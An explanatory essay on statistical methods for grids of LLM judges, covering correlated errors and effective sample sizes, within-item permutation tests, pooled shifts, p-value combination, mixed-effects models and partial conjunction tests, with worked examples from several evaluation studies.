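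Each score compares the ten answers after one history with the ten baseline answers for the same item and model. It is the change in the rate of "yes" after mostly-"yes" histories, and the change in the rate of "no" after the other two kinds. The 8,387 scores averaged −0.054, a drop of about 5 percentage points, with a p-value below 10⁻⁵³ if the scores are independent.

They are far from independent, since 8,387 scores from 63 items means about 133 scores per item. The ICC for items is 0.066, which looks negligible, but the design effect is

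1 + (133 − 1) × 0.066 ≈ 9.7.

Temkit therefore estimates the effective number of scores at about 870, but this corrects only for items. The ICC for models is even smaller, at 0.026, but there are only 12 models, with about 700 scores each. Correcting for both items and models leaves about 300 effective scores.

| Dependence taken into account | Effective number of scores | Average shift in standard errors |
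|---|---|---|
| None | 8,387 | 15.7 |
| Items | about 870 | 5.0 |
| Items and models | about 300 | 3.0 |

The average is still clearly different from zero, but the evidence is much weaker than a p-value of 10⁻⁵³ suggests. The first correction is enough for a claim about these 12 models on similar items, but the second is needed if the claim also covers similar models.

These figures are rough. Temkit also calculated a confidence interval by resampling items, keeping each item's scores together. That interval is about twice as wide as the one that assumes independence, which corresponds to between 2,000 and 3,000 effective scores rather than 870. It is not clear why the two corrections differ so much. Resampling makes fewer assumptions about the pattern of correlation, but 63 items is a small number to resample.

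Resampling items also changes one of the paper's conclusions. For forum comments, the ordinary test gives a corrected p-value below 10⁻⁷, but the interval from resampling items runs from −0.23 to +0.01 standard deviations, which includes zero. Only 21 items are about forum comments, and having thousands of scores doesn't make up for having so few items.

Up to 12 scores for each item and model share one baseline, but this causes less of a problem than in Soumik's grid. If the baseline happens to contain too many "no" answers, it lowers the eight scores based on "no" and raises the four based on "yes". Much of the error therefore cancels in the average, but it remains in any analysis of one kind of history.

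Ten of the 12 models have negative averages, from −0.016 for Qwen3.5 4B to −0.129 for Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen3 4B (+0.025) and Qwen3 30B (+0.032) have positive averages. After a Bonferroni correction, nine models are significantly negative and one, Qwen3 4B, is significantly positive. However, these tests treat a model's scores on the same item as independent. A more cautious analysis treats each model's average as a single observation. The mean of the 12 averages is −0.055, with a p-value of about 0.003, and a sign test on the ten negative averages out of 12 gives a p-value of 0.039.

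The meaning of the minus sign is less certain. By Temkit's formula, a negative score is a move away from the history's majority verdict, but the paper's headline results present it as a move towards that verdict. Taken literally, the formula implies that all three kinds of history made the models say "yes" more often on average. The paper's token probabilities for two models judging code also show "yes" becoming more likely after both one-sided histories. Correcting for dependence cannot settle what the sign means, or fix the separate error in the program that extracts the answers.

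### Judges that resemble one another

The three models in Temkit's study whose effects were positive or closest to zero all belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. With 12 models, that could be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if related models react alike. A grid with six Qwen models would have produced a different count.

Several recent studies measure how alike judges are by comparing their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items, each asking whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine judges are worth

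9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With that correlation, adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above about 2.6.

Other panels give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, used 21 combinations of model and prompt, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges built from five open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

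Models from different developers can make correlated errors, so counting each developer once or clustering standard errors by vendor does not fully account for the dependence. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers and found an average error correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Three Gemini models, all from one developer, had a lower correlation of 0.42. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07, so a difference in capability may add more independent evidence than a difference in developer.

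Hossain and colleagues also tested whether ten judges preferred the better answers in panels of 100 pairs. One test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, and the other treated each pair as a single observation. On one category of questions, the first test was significant in 79% of panels and the second in 52%. In 28% of panels, only the first was significant. On two other categories, including mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of panels, so the harm from assuming independence depends on how close the result is to the cut-off as well as on the correlation.

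These effective numbers don't apply directly to a sign test across cells, because they describe mistakes in single verdicts, and a mistake that a judge makes both at baseline and under treatment cancels in the shift. The relevant correlation is between the judges' changes from baseline to treatment, scored +1, 0 or −1 for each item. It could well be lower than 0.39, but the studies of judges' errors do not measure it. Anyone running a grid can calculate it from their own verdicts or use a test that doesn't need it.

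### Shuffling labels within items

A permutation test builds the null distribution from the data instead of using the binomial formula. This distribution shows how the count of positive cells would vary if the condition names were arbitrary.

1. For each item, collect the verdicts of every judge under every condition, including the baseline.
2. Compute the shift in every cell and count the positive ones, leaving out zeros.
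3. For each item, shuffle the condition labels at random. Use the same shuffle for all judges, but draw a new one for the next item.
4. Recompute every shift from the shuffled data, including the baselines, and count the positive ones again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times. The one-sided p-value is the share of counts at least as high as the real one, with the real count included among them. For a two-sided test, measure how far the share of positive cells is from one half, in either direction.

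With only one treatment, step 3 is a single coin toss per item that determines whether to swap baseline and treatment for every judge. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this version to compare pairs of models that classify 900 Reddit comments. For each comment, a coin toss determines whether to swap the two models' predictions, while the correct label stays fixed.

Using the same shuffle for all judges preserves the dependence. Suppose a response made all five judges more lenient under a notice. A swap makes all five stricter on it, so they still agree, and the shuffled counts vary as much as they should. Flipping a separate coin for each judge would destroy the agreement and bring back the false precision of the binomial test. The shuffle also accounts for the shared baseline, because in every shuffle one set of verdicts serves as the baseline for several cells.

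Brain researchers use the same idea to combine many measurements of the same people. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* describes how to run every test on the same shuffles, then combine the results of each shuffle into one statistic. *Joint Analysis of Cortical Area and Thickness* explains that the synchronized shuffles capture the dependence between the tests without a model of it. The main requirement is *exchangeability*, which means that if there were no effect, the data would be just as likely with the labels swapped.

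The unit of shuffling should be the largest group of items that might react together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on setting up software, groups variants of the same task into 14 families. To compare two agents, it scores each task +1, 0 or −1 and flips the signs of a whole family at once. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to do this, few enough to try all of them. For one pair of agents, 24 of them gave a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.0015. For another pair, 9,728 did, so p = 0.59.

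Soumik's grid has a similar structure, because the 400 comparisons reuse only 80 MT-Bench questions. Shuffling by question would be safer than shuffling by comparison. The paper's release includes the verdict for every item, so anyone could run the test on the 18 gains out of 20. The published tables for the grid of Gupta and colleagues are not enough to run it.

*PerfArena* (2026), a contest between LLMs to write fast code, is an example of shuffling too finely. Each problem appears in several programming languages, and results for a problem are correlated across languages, so the paper resamples whole problems to estimate differences between two models. But to test whether the models differ at all, it shuffles their names separately within each cell. If a model that does well on a problem in one language tends to do well on it in the others, separate shuffles remove that correlation and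 can make the result look too significant.

Accounting for the dependence slightly reduces power. In the simulations of *Multi-level block permutation*, shuffles that kept related observations together had the correct false-positive rate but were slightly less likely to detect real effects, while shuffles that ignored the relations had too many false positives. The only exception was sign-flipping, which was not valid when the errors were skewed. This could matter for a grid in which a few items react strongly in one direction and many react weakly in the other.

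A significant result from the permutation test is evidence against the global null, the hypothesis that no condition has an effect in any cell. The test corrects for shared baselines, shared items and judges that react alike to those items, but not for anything that affects a whole condition at once. For example, if a developer updates a model between the baseline run and the treatment runs, any resulting change in verdicts will coincide with the change in condition labels, and the test will count it as a treatment effect.

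The shuffles also can't extend the result to judges that nobody tested, because they show how the count varies by chance across items while the list of judges stays the same. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* makes a related point about paired comparisons, which rest on the sample of items and not on the small number of models. A test of a claim about judges in general would have to treat the judges as the sample. Soumik tested five, which is too few for a two-sided sign test to reach significance. The five are also not independent draws from the judges people might use, because two are versions of Gemini 2.5.

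## When is it better to pool the effects than to count them?

A sign test gives a shift of −0.7 points the same weight as one of −9.8. Averaging the shifts takes their sizes into account, which usually raises the power, and it also estimates the size of the effect. But the shifts have to be in the same units, and a few extreme cells can dominate the average.

### The pooled shift

The simplest *pooled shift* is the plain average of the cells' shifts. If the K cells are independent, its standard error is

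√(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_K²) / K.

When every cell has the same standard error, the standard error of the pooled shift is that value divided by √K. In the running example it is 2.0/√20 ≈ 0.45 points. The true shift of 2 points is then about 4.5 standard errors from zero, which gives the pooled test over 99% power, compared with 92% for the sign test. The gap is wider when the true shift is only 1 point in every cell, with 61% power for the pooled test and 38% for the sign test.

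If the pooled estimate exactly matched the true shift, its 95% confidence interval would run from 1.1 to 2.9 points. The sign test gives no comparable range for the size of the shift, because 17 positive cells out of 20 could come from tiny shifts measured very precisely or from large shifts measured imprecisely.

The formula above is too optimistic when cells share items or a baseline. If the cells use the same items, there is an easy fix that requires no estimate of the correlations:

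1. Score each item +1, 0 or −1 in every cell, as before.
2. Average each item's scores over all the cells, which leaves one number per item.
3. The mean of these numbers is the pooled shift, and their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items is its standard error.

If a response softens every judge's verdict, its average is large, and the spread between items reflects that. If the 20 cells come from five otherwise independent judges, each with four conditions measured against one baseline, the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.71 points and the power falls to 81%. The sign test, with its threshold raised to 17 cells, has 60% power.

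A *precision-weighted* average, unlike a plain one, weights each cell by 1/SE². This gives the smallest possible standard error for independent cells, but it can estimate something other than the plain average effect across cells. Take two judges with 300 items each. A notice moves the first by 1 point, with 5% of items discordant, and the second by 6 points, with 20% discordant. The plain average is 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.4. Precision weighting gives the first judge four times the weight of the second because it has fewer discordant items, so the average is 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.2.

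The precision-weighted estimate is better if the true shift is the same in both cells, but if the judges really differ, it mostly describes the judge that reacts less. Large shifts require many discordant items, so precision weighting tends to pull the average towards zero, and a cell with no discordant items would get infinite weight. For a claim about judges in general, equal weights are usually safer.

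### Combining p-values

Some grids mix accuracy, ratings and other measures that have no common unit. Researchers can still combine the cells' p-values, and two methods are standard. Fisher's method computes

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K).

If no cell has an effect and the cells are independent, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. For 20 cells, its average is 40, and a sum above 55.8 is significant at the 0.05 level.

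Stouffer's method converts each one-sided p-value into a z-score, the number of standard errors it corresponds to, then divides their sum by √K, where K is the number of cells. The result follows a standard normal distribution if there is no effect. When all cells have the same standard error, this is the same as testing the unweighted average shift.

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods handle disagreement between cells differently. Two one-sided p-values of 0.10 combine to 0.056 with Fisher and 0.035 with Stouffer. For p-values of 0.01 and 0.90, Fisher gives 0.051 and Stouffer gives 0.23, because the second z-score is negative and cancels much of the first. Every term in Fisher's sum is positive, so a cell with an effect in the wrong direction adds little to the sum but cannot reduce it.

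When pooling p-values, it matters whether they are one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided p-value contains no direction, so ten positive cells and ten negative ones look the same as 20 positive ones. In the running example, Fisher's method has about 78% power with two-sided inputs, well below the sign test. One-sided inputs keep the direction but require a prediction of it. *Karl Pearson's Meta-Analysis Revisited* (Owen, 2009) discusses two studies that each have a one-sided p-value of 0.99. Fisher's method combines these to 0.9998, which looks like no evidence, although both studies point strongly opposite to the predicted direction. If the same studies' two-sided p-values of 0.02 are used instead, the combined p-value is 0.0035.

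In 1934, Karl Pearson proposed a test for effects that share the same direction when that direction isn't known in advance. It runs Fisher's method once with one-sided p-values for a positive effect and once with those for a negative effect, then takes the smaller combined p-value. Pearson did not correct for running the method twice, but doubling the smaller p-value does so almost exactly. Owen proves that the true false-positive rate at the 0.05 level is then between 4.94% and 5%.

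Statisticians neglected Pearson's test for over 50 years because an influential 1954 paper analysed a different formula under his name and found it defective. Owen needed such a test to screen 8,932 mouse genes for links with age in 16 tissues. An age-related gene might have an effect in only some tissues, and the effect could even be reversed in one of them, but most of its effects should have the same sign. Effects in many grids of judges follow a similar pattern. In the running example, Pearson's test has just under 99% power without requiring a prediction about direction.

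The thresholds for all these combinations assume that the cells are independent. When cells share items, researchers can instead use the permutation test described earlier, recomputing the combined statistic after each shuffle of the condition labels.

### Two strong cells among 20

So far every cell has had the same shift. Suppose instead that two of the 20 cells have a true shift of 10 points and the other 18 have none, perhaps because two judges have a particular weakness.

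A shift of 10 points is five standard errors, and the Bonferroni threshold for 20 cells is 3.02 standard errors. Each of the two cells therefore passes about 98% of the time, and the chance of missing both is below one in 1,000. A test of the pooled shift has only about 60% power because the average true shift is 1 point. As in the earlier example with four strong cells, the sign test is nearly useless, with about 5% power and a false-positive rate of 4%.

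The table adds a middle case in which half the cells have a shift of 4 points. Every test is two-sided at the 0.05 level and assumes independent cells. The Bonferroni row gives the chance that at least one real effect passes the corrected threshold.

| Test | 2 points in all 20 cells | 4 points in 10 cells | 10 points in 2 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cell with Bonferroni | 35% | 81% | over 99% |
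| Sign test | 92% | 57% | 5% |
| Pooled shift | 99% | 99% | 61% |
| Fisher, two-sided inputs | 78% | 99% | over 99% |
| Pearson | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The first two columns have the same average shift, so the pooled shift has the same power in both. The sign test loses more than a third of its power, because doubling the shift in ten cells makes them only slightly more likely to have the right sign, while the other ten, now with no shift, are equally likely to have either sign.

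Pearson's test looks like the best choice everywhere partly because a 10-point shift is so large. If the two cells each had a true shift of 6 points, Bonferroni would detect at least one of them 74% of the time, and Pearson's test would be significant a little over 60% of the time. The power of the pooled-shift test would fall to 27%.

Owen made a more systematic comparison with 16 effects, choosing their size so that a test on the sum of squared z-scores always had 80% power. When only a few effects were real, the best test summed the squared z-scores separately on each side of zero and took the larger sum. Pearson's test was best when an intermediate number were real, and Stouffer's was best only when all or nearly all were. Reversing the sign of one real effect weakened Stouffer's test most.

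A researcher who expects a slight bias in every judge should use the pooled shift, which also estimates the size of the bias. Someone looking for a strong bias in a few unknown cells should test each cell and correct for multiple comparisons, which also shows where the bias is. Pearson's test suits a grid whose pattern is hard to predict, but it doesn't show the size or location of the bias. The sign test is never the most powerful choice in these examples, but it is useful when a paper reports only the direction of each result or when the standard errors are not trustworthy.

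Researchers need to choose the test before they see the shifts, because running all five and reporting the smallest p-value would be another case of selection.

### When items and judges are samples

The pooled shift calculated from item averages describes the judges in the grid. Extending it to other judges requires some allowance for how much judges differ. A *mixed-effects model* makes that allowance by treating both items and judges as samples from larger populations. For a yes-or-no verdict with probability p, one version is

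ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + item + judge + (b + item response + judge response) × treatment,

where treatment is 0 at baseline and 1 with the notice. The left side is the log-odds of the verdict. The item and judge terms allow some responses to look worse than others and some judges to be stricter. The two response terms allow the notice to affect some items and judges more than others, and b is the average effect.

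The model treats the item and judge terms as *random effects*, meaning draws from normal distributions centred on zero, and estimates the widths of those distributions. It tests b with all the judges together, unlike Soumik's separate regressions for each judge.

The estimate is less precise for the wider claim. Suppose the running example has five judges with four independent cells each, and the judges' true responses vary around a mean of 2 points with a standard deviation of 1.5. The items contribute 0.45² ≈ 0.2 to the variance of the pooled shift and the choice of judges contributes 1.5²/5 = 0.45, so the standard error rises to 0.81 points. The critical value also rises, from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors, because five averages give a poor estimate of how much judges vary. The power falls from 99% to a little under 50%. More items would hardly help, so the study would need more judges.

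A mixed model also improves the estimates for single cells by *shrinking* them towards the mean. If the true shifts have a standard deviation of τ and a cell's standard error is SE, the best estimate for the cell is

mean + τ² / (τ² + SE²) × (measured shift − mean).

With a mean of 2 points, a standard error of 2 and τ = 1, the fraction is 1/5, so a measured shift of 6 points shrinks to 2.8. This counteracts the exaggeration in cells that stand out. In the running example τ is zero, so shrinking every cell all the way to the mean would be correct.

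The model estimates τ from the spread of the measured shifts, minus the part that noise explains, and with only 20 cells the estimate is rough. The normal distribution can also fit the true shifts poorly. For example, if two cells have true shifts of 10 points and the other 18 have none, τ is 3, and the formula would shrink a correctly measured shift of 10 points to 7.2.

Hierarchical Bayesian models have the same structure but start from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data. They update it on the data to produce a *posterior* for every quantity, including τ. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, applies these models to LLM judges. In one example, three people and three LLMs score answers from 1 to 10. The model assumes that each grader's tendency to be strict or generous is drawn from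 a normal distribution for its type, human or LLM. It estimates the average tendency of each type and each grader's departure from that average. For graders with few scores, the model also uses information from others of the same type, which statisticians call partial pooling.

In that example people score higher than LLMs on average, but the data are simulated, so the example demonstrates the method and is not evidence about real judges. It also pools how generous graders are, but a grid needs to pool how strongly each judge reacts to a notice (the judge-response term in the equation above). In another example, Dubois and colleagues include terms for items and for combinations of grader and item, but as separate coefficients that are not drawn from a common distribution.

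Treating judges as random isn't always appropriate. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which studies how to allocate judges when scoring a model, treats the test scenarios as random but gives each judge in a pool a fixed offset, with the offsets summing to zero. The target is the average score from that pool. This is sensible for a company that will keep using the same judges, but a paper about "LLM judges" normally makes a broader claim.

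Researchers have started using these models on real grids. *DEPART* (2026) fits one to accuracies from a grid in which every LLM is tested on every benchmark in every language. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a general framework for evaluations with a nested structure. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. On tests of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to which data were available than the bootstrap estimates.

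The main drawback of mixed models is the number of assumptions they make. NIST, the US standards agency, found that, when well specified, they gave accuracy estimates similar to those of simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently, but relied on more assumptions about the data. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that they are hard to fit to small evaluation datasets. With five judges, the data contain little information about how much judges vary, so the prior can largely determine the answer. A plain average with a suitable standard error is easier to check.

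### Twenty-five judges and two wordings

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, use a plain average to test whether rewording a judge's instructions changes its verdicts. For example, one wording asks whether a statement is factually correct and another whether it is accurate. The 880 items cover four tasks:

- Factuality: is a statement true?
- Coherence: how well does a summary hold together, from 1 to 5?
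- Relevance: which of two passages better answers a query?
- Preference: which of two responses is better?

Judges sometimes change their verdicts on identical prompts, so the researchers also sent the same wording twice. Each cell is one judge on one task, and its effect is the agreement between the two wordings minus the agreement between repeats of the same wording. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict on 100% of items when the wording stayed the same and on 66.8% when it changed, an effect of −33.2 percentage points.

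Of the 100 possible cells, two had too little data because the researchers ran out of credit for paid model access. They excluded another 11 in which repeats agreed less than 90% of the time, which left 87. This exclusion affects the estimates because repeat agreement is part of the effect itself. Including those 11 cells would change the average loss from 18.1 points to 15.8 on coherence and from 3.4 to 3.9 on relevance, but the pooled conclusions would still hold.

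In 36 of the 87 cells, Bellibatlu and colleagues estimate an effect smaller than the cell's own minimum detectable effect. At least 17 of these 36 cells must still be significant, because 68 of the 87 are significant with the false discovery rate controlled at 10%. Like Kotawala's unresolved comparisons, these cells can be significant and still fall short of 2.80 standard errors, so the researchers go too far in calling them uninformative. The 36 cells do show that many of the tests were too small to reliably detect effects of the size estimated, and the researchers rest their main claims on one pooled test per task.

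Bellibatlu and colleagues computed each pooled estimate as an unweighted average over judges, so that a claim about judges in general would not depend mostly on those with the narrowest intervals.

The judges are not independent, however. The 25 come from eight vendors, and seven are Alibaba's Qwen models. A *cluster-robust* standard error accounts for this by adding up the deviations from the overall average for each vendor's judges, then squaring each vendor's total. Suppose four judges deviate from the average by +1, +1, −1 and −1. Treated separately, their squares sum to 4. If the first two come from one vendor and the last two from another, the vendor totals are +2 and −2, whose squares sum to 8, so the estimated variance doubles. (The full formula also has a small correction for the number of clusters.) If each vendor had one judge at +1 and one at −1, each total would be zero, so clustering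 raises the standard error only when judges from the same vendor tend to deviate in the same direction.

In *JudgeSense*, clustering made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. The critical value is also higher because it depends on the number of vendors, not judges. It is 2.36 standard errors with eight vendors and 2.57 with the six that remain for coherence.

| Task | Cells used | Cells below their own minimum | Average effect, points | Clustered standard error | p-value against a 2-point loss |
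|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0 | −18.1 | 2.6 | 0.003 |
| Factuality | 24 | 10 | −5.7 | 1.2 | 0.023 |
| Preference | 20 | 13 | −4.5 | 1.2 | 0.083 |
| Relevance | 24 | 13 | −3.4 | 1.0 | 0.106 |

All four averages differ significantly from zero, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.013. The last column tests the stricter claim that rewording lowers agreement by more than 2 points, and only coherence and factuality are significant. Its p-values include the Holm correction for four tests. The paper says its own p-values are also corrected, but they match the uncorrected values calculated from the averages and standard errors. For instance, the printed p-value for preference is 0.0416, which would be significant without correction but rises to 0.083 with it. The paper's conclusions about significance agree with the corrected values.

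If the judges were independent, all four tasks would have passed the 2-point test. Even the clustered results may be somewhat optimistic, because cluster-robust standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters and one is much larger than the rest.

Another analysis in the paper resamples the source documents behind the items while holding the list of judges fixed. Its interval for relevance is −4.6 to −3.0 points, entirely beyond the 2-point threshold, which supports the claim that these judges lose more than 2 points on average from rewording. This doesn't contradict the table, because the clustered test examines whether the same would hold for judges from other vendors.

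### Why zero was the wrong comparison

The effect in *JudgeSense* can't be positive except by chance. Suppose a judge gives verdict k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other. Two repeats of the first wording agree with probability Σp_k², two repeats of the second with probability Σq_k², and one answer to each with probability Σp_k q_k. The agreement between wordings minus the average agreement between repeats is

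Σp_k q_k − ½(Σp_k² + Σq_k²) = −½ Σ(p_k − q_k)².

The effect is zero if the two wordings have identical answer probabilities and negative otherwise, because a sum of squares is never negative. For example, if a judge answers "yes" 90% of the time to one wording and 80% of the time to the other, answers to the two wordings agree 74% of the time, while repeats of the same wording agree 75% of the time on average. The effect is therefore −1 point.

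Two different prompts will almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so the null hypothesis of zero was false before anyone collected data. Rejecting it shows only that the study was large enough to detect the difference, as Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge. A sign test has the same problem. Of the 87 cells, 83 have a negative effect, three a positive one and one exactly zero. The binomial p-value would be tiny, but the formula had already determined the direction. The direction of an ordinary shift in a grid isn't fixed in advance, because a notice could make judges either stricter or more lenient.

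A more useful test is whether the effect is larger than the *smallest effect of interest*, the smallest amount that would matter in practice. In *JudgeSense* this is 2 points. The test subtracts this threshold from the estimated loss before dividing by the standard error, so the result for relevance is (3.4 − 2)/1.0 = 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.9 needed. In the running example, the pooled shift would have 72% power to show that the effect exceeds 1 point, compared with over 99% to show that it exceeds zero.

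The choice of threshold can decide the result. Bellibatlu and colleagues set theirs after seeing the first judge's results, as they acknowledge. With a threshold of 5 points, only coherence would have passed. A general-purpose default can also be unsuitable. Dubois and colleagues mention a common one of 0.18 on the log-odds scale, which is about 4 points for a judge that calls 35% of responses unsafe. Under that default, the 2-point shift in the running example would count as negligible.

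Researchers can also use a threshold to show that an effect is too small to matter, if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the threshold. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) uses results from many datasets together to estimate the probability that two classification methods are practically equivalent. A small estimate alone isn't enough. Nine of the 24 relevance cells in *JudgeSense* have estimates within 2 points of zero, but because so many relevance cells have low power, the paper doesn't conclude that relevance is unaffected.

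The size of a pooled effect also depends on the answer scale. Coherence has five possible answers and the other tasks have two, so a judge's answers can be inconsistent in more ways on coherence. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the coherence ratings into high and low, the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. They were right to pool within each task, because averaging all four tasks would have mixed these scales.

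### Three judges from one vendor

An earlier version of *JudgeSense* used only three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. The most and least sensitive judges differed by 1.4 to 12.2 points, depending on the task, while the gap between each judge's most and least affected tasks was 12.4 to 16.2 points.

The difference disappeared with judges from more vendors. The gap between judges is 12 to 13 points on three tasks and 27 on coherence. The median gap between tasks is 14.6 points among the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks. The three original judges had similar results because they were similar models, and Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the claim.

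More items would not have revealed the mistake, since they would only have measured the same three models more precisely. Clustering by vendor could not have corrected it either, because all three models came from one vendor, and a single cluster provides no information about how much vendors differ.

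## What does a significant aggregate result say about individual cells?

Suppose 17 of the 20 cells in a grid lean towards leniency and the sign test gives p = 0.003. A researcher might conclude that at least one cell has an effect, that the average shift is lenient, that most cells have a lenient effect, or that a particular cell does. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

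| Conclusion | Tests that support it |
|---|---|
| Some cell has an effect | Sign test across cells, Fisher's method, Pearson's test, permutation test |
| The average shift is not zero | Pooled shift |
| Most cells have an effect in the same direction | Partial conjunction test, explained below |
| This cell has an effect | A test on that cell, corrected for the number of cells |

If two of 20 cells shift by 10 points and the rest don't shift, the average shift is 1 point even though 90% of the cells have no effect. If 11 cells shift by +1 point and nine by −3, most shifts are positive but the average is −0.8. The weakest conclusion is that some cell has an effect, because it follows from any of the others and a single unusual cell can make it true. Heller and Solari (2023) give the same warning about medical reviews in *Simultaneous directional inference*, where one study with unusual participants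 or a bias can be enough to reject the global null hypothesis that no study has an effect.

### The share of positive cells

The sign test counts every positive cell, including those that are positive by chance, so it can be significant even when fewer than half the cells have an effect. Suppose nine of 20 cells have large positive shifts and the other 11 have none. Significance requires 15 positive cells, so the test is significant whenever at least six of the 11 null cells come out positive, which happens half the time.

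The percentage of positive cells can mislead in the same way. McKenzie and Brennan ran a sign test on their maternity trials and calculated a confidence interval for the 83% that favored midwives. Nikolakopoulos (2020), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, objects to both. The binomial distribution requires every trial to have the same chance of a positive result, but that chance depends on the trial's true effect and sample size. When the chances differ, the number of positive trials follows a *Poisson-binomial* distribution.

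Nikolakopoulos illustrates the problem with 12 hypothetical trials. In ten, the treatment has a small true benefit and a 55% chance of a positive result, while in the other two it does harm and the chance is 5%. The treatment helps in 83% of the trials, but the sign test is significant for harm 2.5% of the time and for benefit only 0.5% of the time. The usual 95% intervals contain the true 83% only about 12% of the time.

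These trials are extreme, as Nikolakopoulos acknowledges. A 55% chance corresponds to a true effect of only 0.13 standard errors, while a 5% chance corresponds to −1.64. The average effect is therefore negative, and a test that tends to indicate harm isn't clearly wrong.

The intervals fail mainly because they estimate a different quantity. The share of positive results estimates the average chance of a positive result, which is 47% here, and not the share of trials with a true benefit. This gap exists even when all cells are alike. In the running example every true shift is positive, but only 84% of the measured shifts are. If anything, unequal chances make the count slightly less variable than a binomial count with the same average. With chances πᵢ that average π̄ over K cells, its variance is

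Kπ̄(1 − π̄) − Σ(πᵢ − π̄)².

The sign test is still valid against the global null if the cells are independent. The chance of a positive shift differs between cells only when some of them have an effect, as Nikolakopoulos's argument also implies. The one-sided test is also valid when some cells have negative effects, because those only make positive results rarer. A significant one-sided result therefore shows that at least one cell has a positive shift, but not how many do.

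### At least how many cells have an effect?

A *partial conjunction test* can support a claim about a minimum number of cells. Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed the general method in 2008, and Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, applied it to comparisons of language software across many datasets. To test whether at least u of K cells have an effect:

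1. Set aside the u − 1 cells with the smallest p-values, as if their effects were certainly real.
2. Run a test of the global null on the remaining K − u + 1 cells.
3. If it is significant, conclude that at least u cells have an effect.

If fewer than u cells have an effect, at least K − u + 1 have none. The cells left after step 1 have the largest p-values in the grid, so they show no stronger evidence of an effect than the same number of null cells would. The test is therefore significant at most 5% of the time in this case. The largest u for which the test passes at u and at every smaller value is a lower bound on the number of cells with an effect, and the chance that this bound is too high is at most 5%.

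The sign test can serve as the global test in step 2. With 17 of 20 cells positive, testing for at least eight real effects means setting aside seven positive cells. That leaves 10 positive cells out of 13, with a one-sided p-value of 0.046. Testing for at least nine leaves 9 out of 12, with p = 0.073. At the 0.05 level, the grid therefore supports a positive shift in at least eight cells. Supporting one in a majority of cells (11 or more) would require at least 19 of the 20 to be positive.

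In Gupta and colleagues' leniency grid, 46 of the 62 cells that moved (74%) are lenient. The same calculation supports a lenient effect in only 19 of them (31%). Even that number is too high because the cells share baselines and responses.

### One test worked through

Using p-values instead of signs accounts for the strength of each result. Dror and colleagues compared two parsers, Mate and Redshift, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Mate was more accurate on all seven kinds of English text tested, but only by 0.4 to 1.0 points. The p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.0046, 0.0376, 0.0823, 0.0912, 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662.

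To test for at least five real differences, set aside the four smallest p-values and apply Fisher's method to the other three:

−2 × (ln 0.0969 + ln 0.0979 + ln 0.1662) = 12.9.

With three p-values, the sum has six degrees of freedom and exceeds the significance threshold of 12.6, so the test passes. The table gives the results for each possible minimum up to the first that fails.

| Minimum number of real differences | p-values combined | Fisher's sum | Combined p-value |
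|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 40.0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 6 | 29.3 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 5 | 22.7 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 4 | 17.7 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 3 | 12.9 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 2 | 8.2 | 0.083 |

Mate is therefore better on at least five of the seven kinds of text. Only two of the seven p-values are below 0.05, and only one, for news magazines, remains significant after a Holm correction. The test supports the count but doesn't identify which five, and naming the five with the smallest p-values would not have the same protection against error.

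Fisher's method assumes independent cells, which is reasonable here because each kind of text has its own sentences. Dror and colleagues also simulated 100 cells with no effects, about two-thirds of them correlated. Fisher's version falsely detected at least one effect 23% of the time, compared with 4.6% for a version based on Bonferroni. The Bonferroni version multiplies the u-th smallest p-value by K − u + 1 and is valid under any dependence, so it is the safer choice for judges that grade the same items, but it has much less power. For the two parsers, it gives 7 × 0.0046 = 0.032 for at least one difference and 6 × 0.0376 = 0.23 for at least two, so the lower bound on the number of differences is one.

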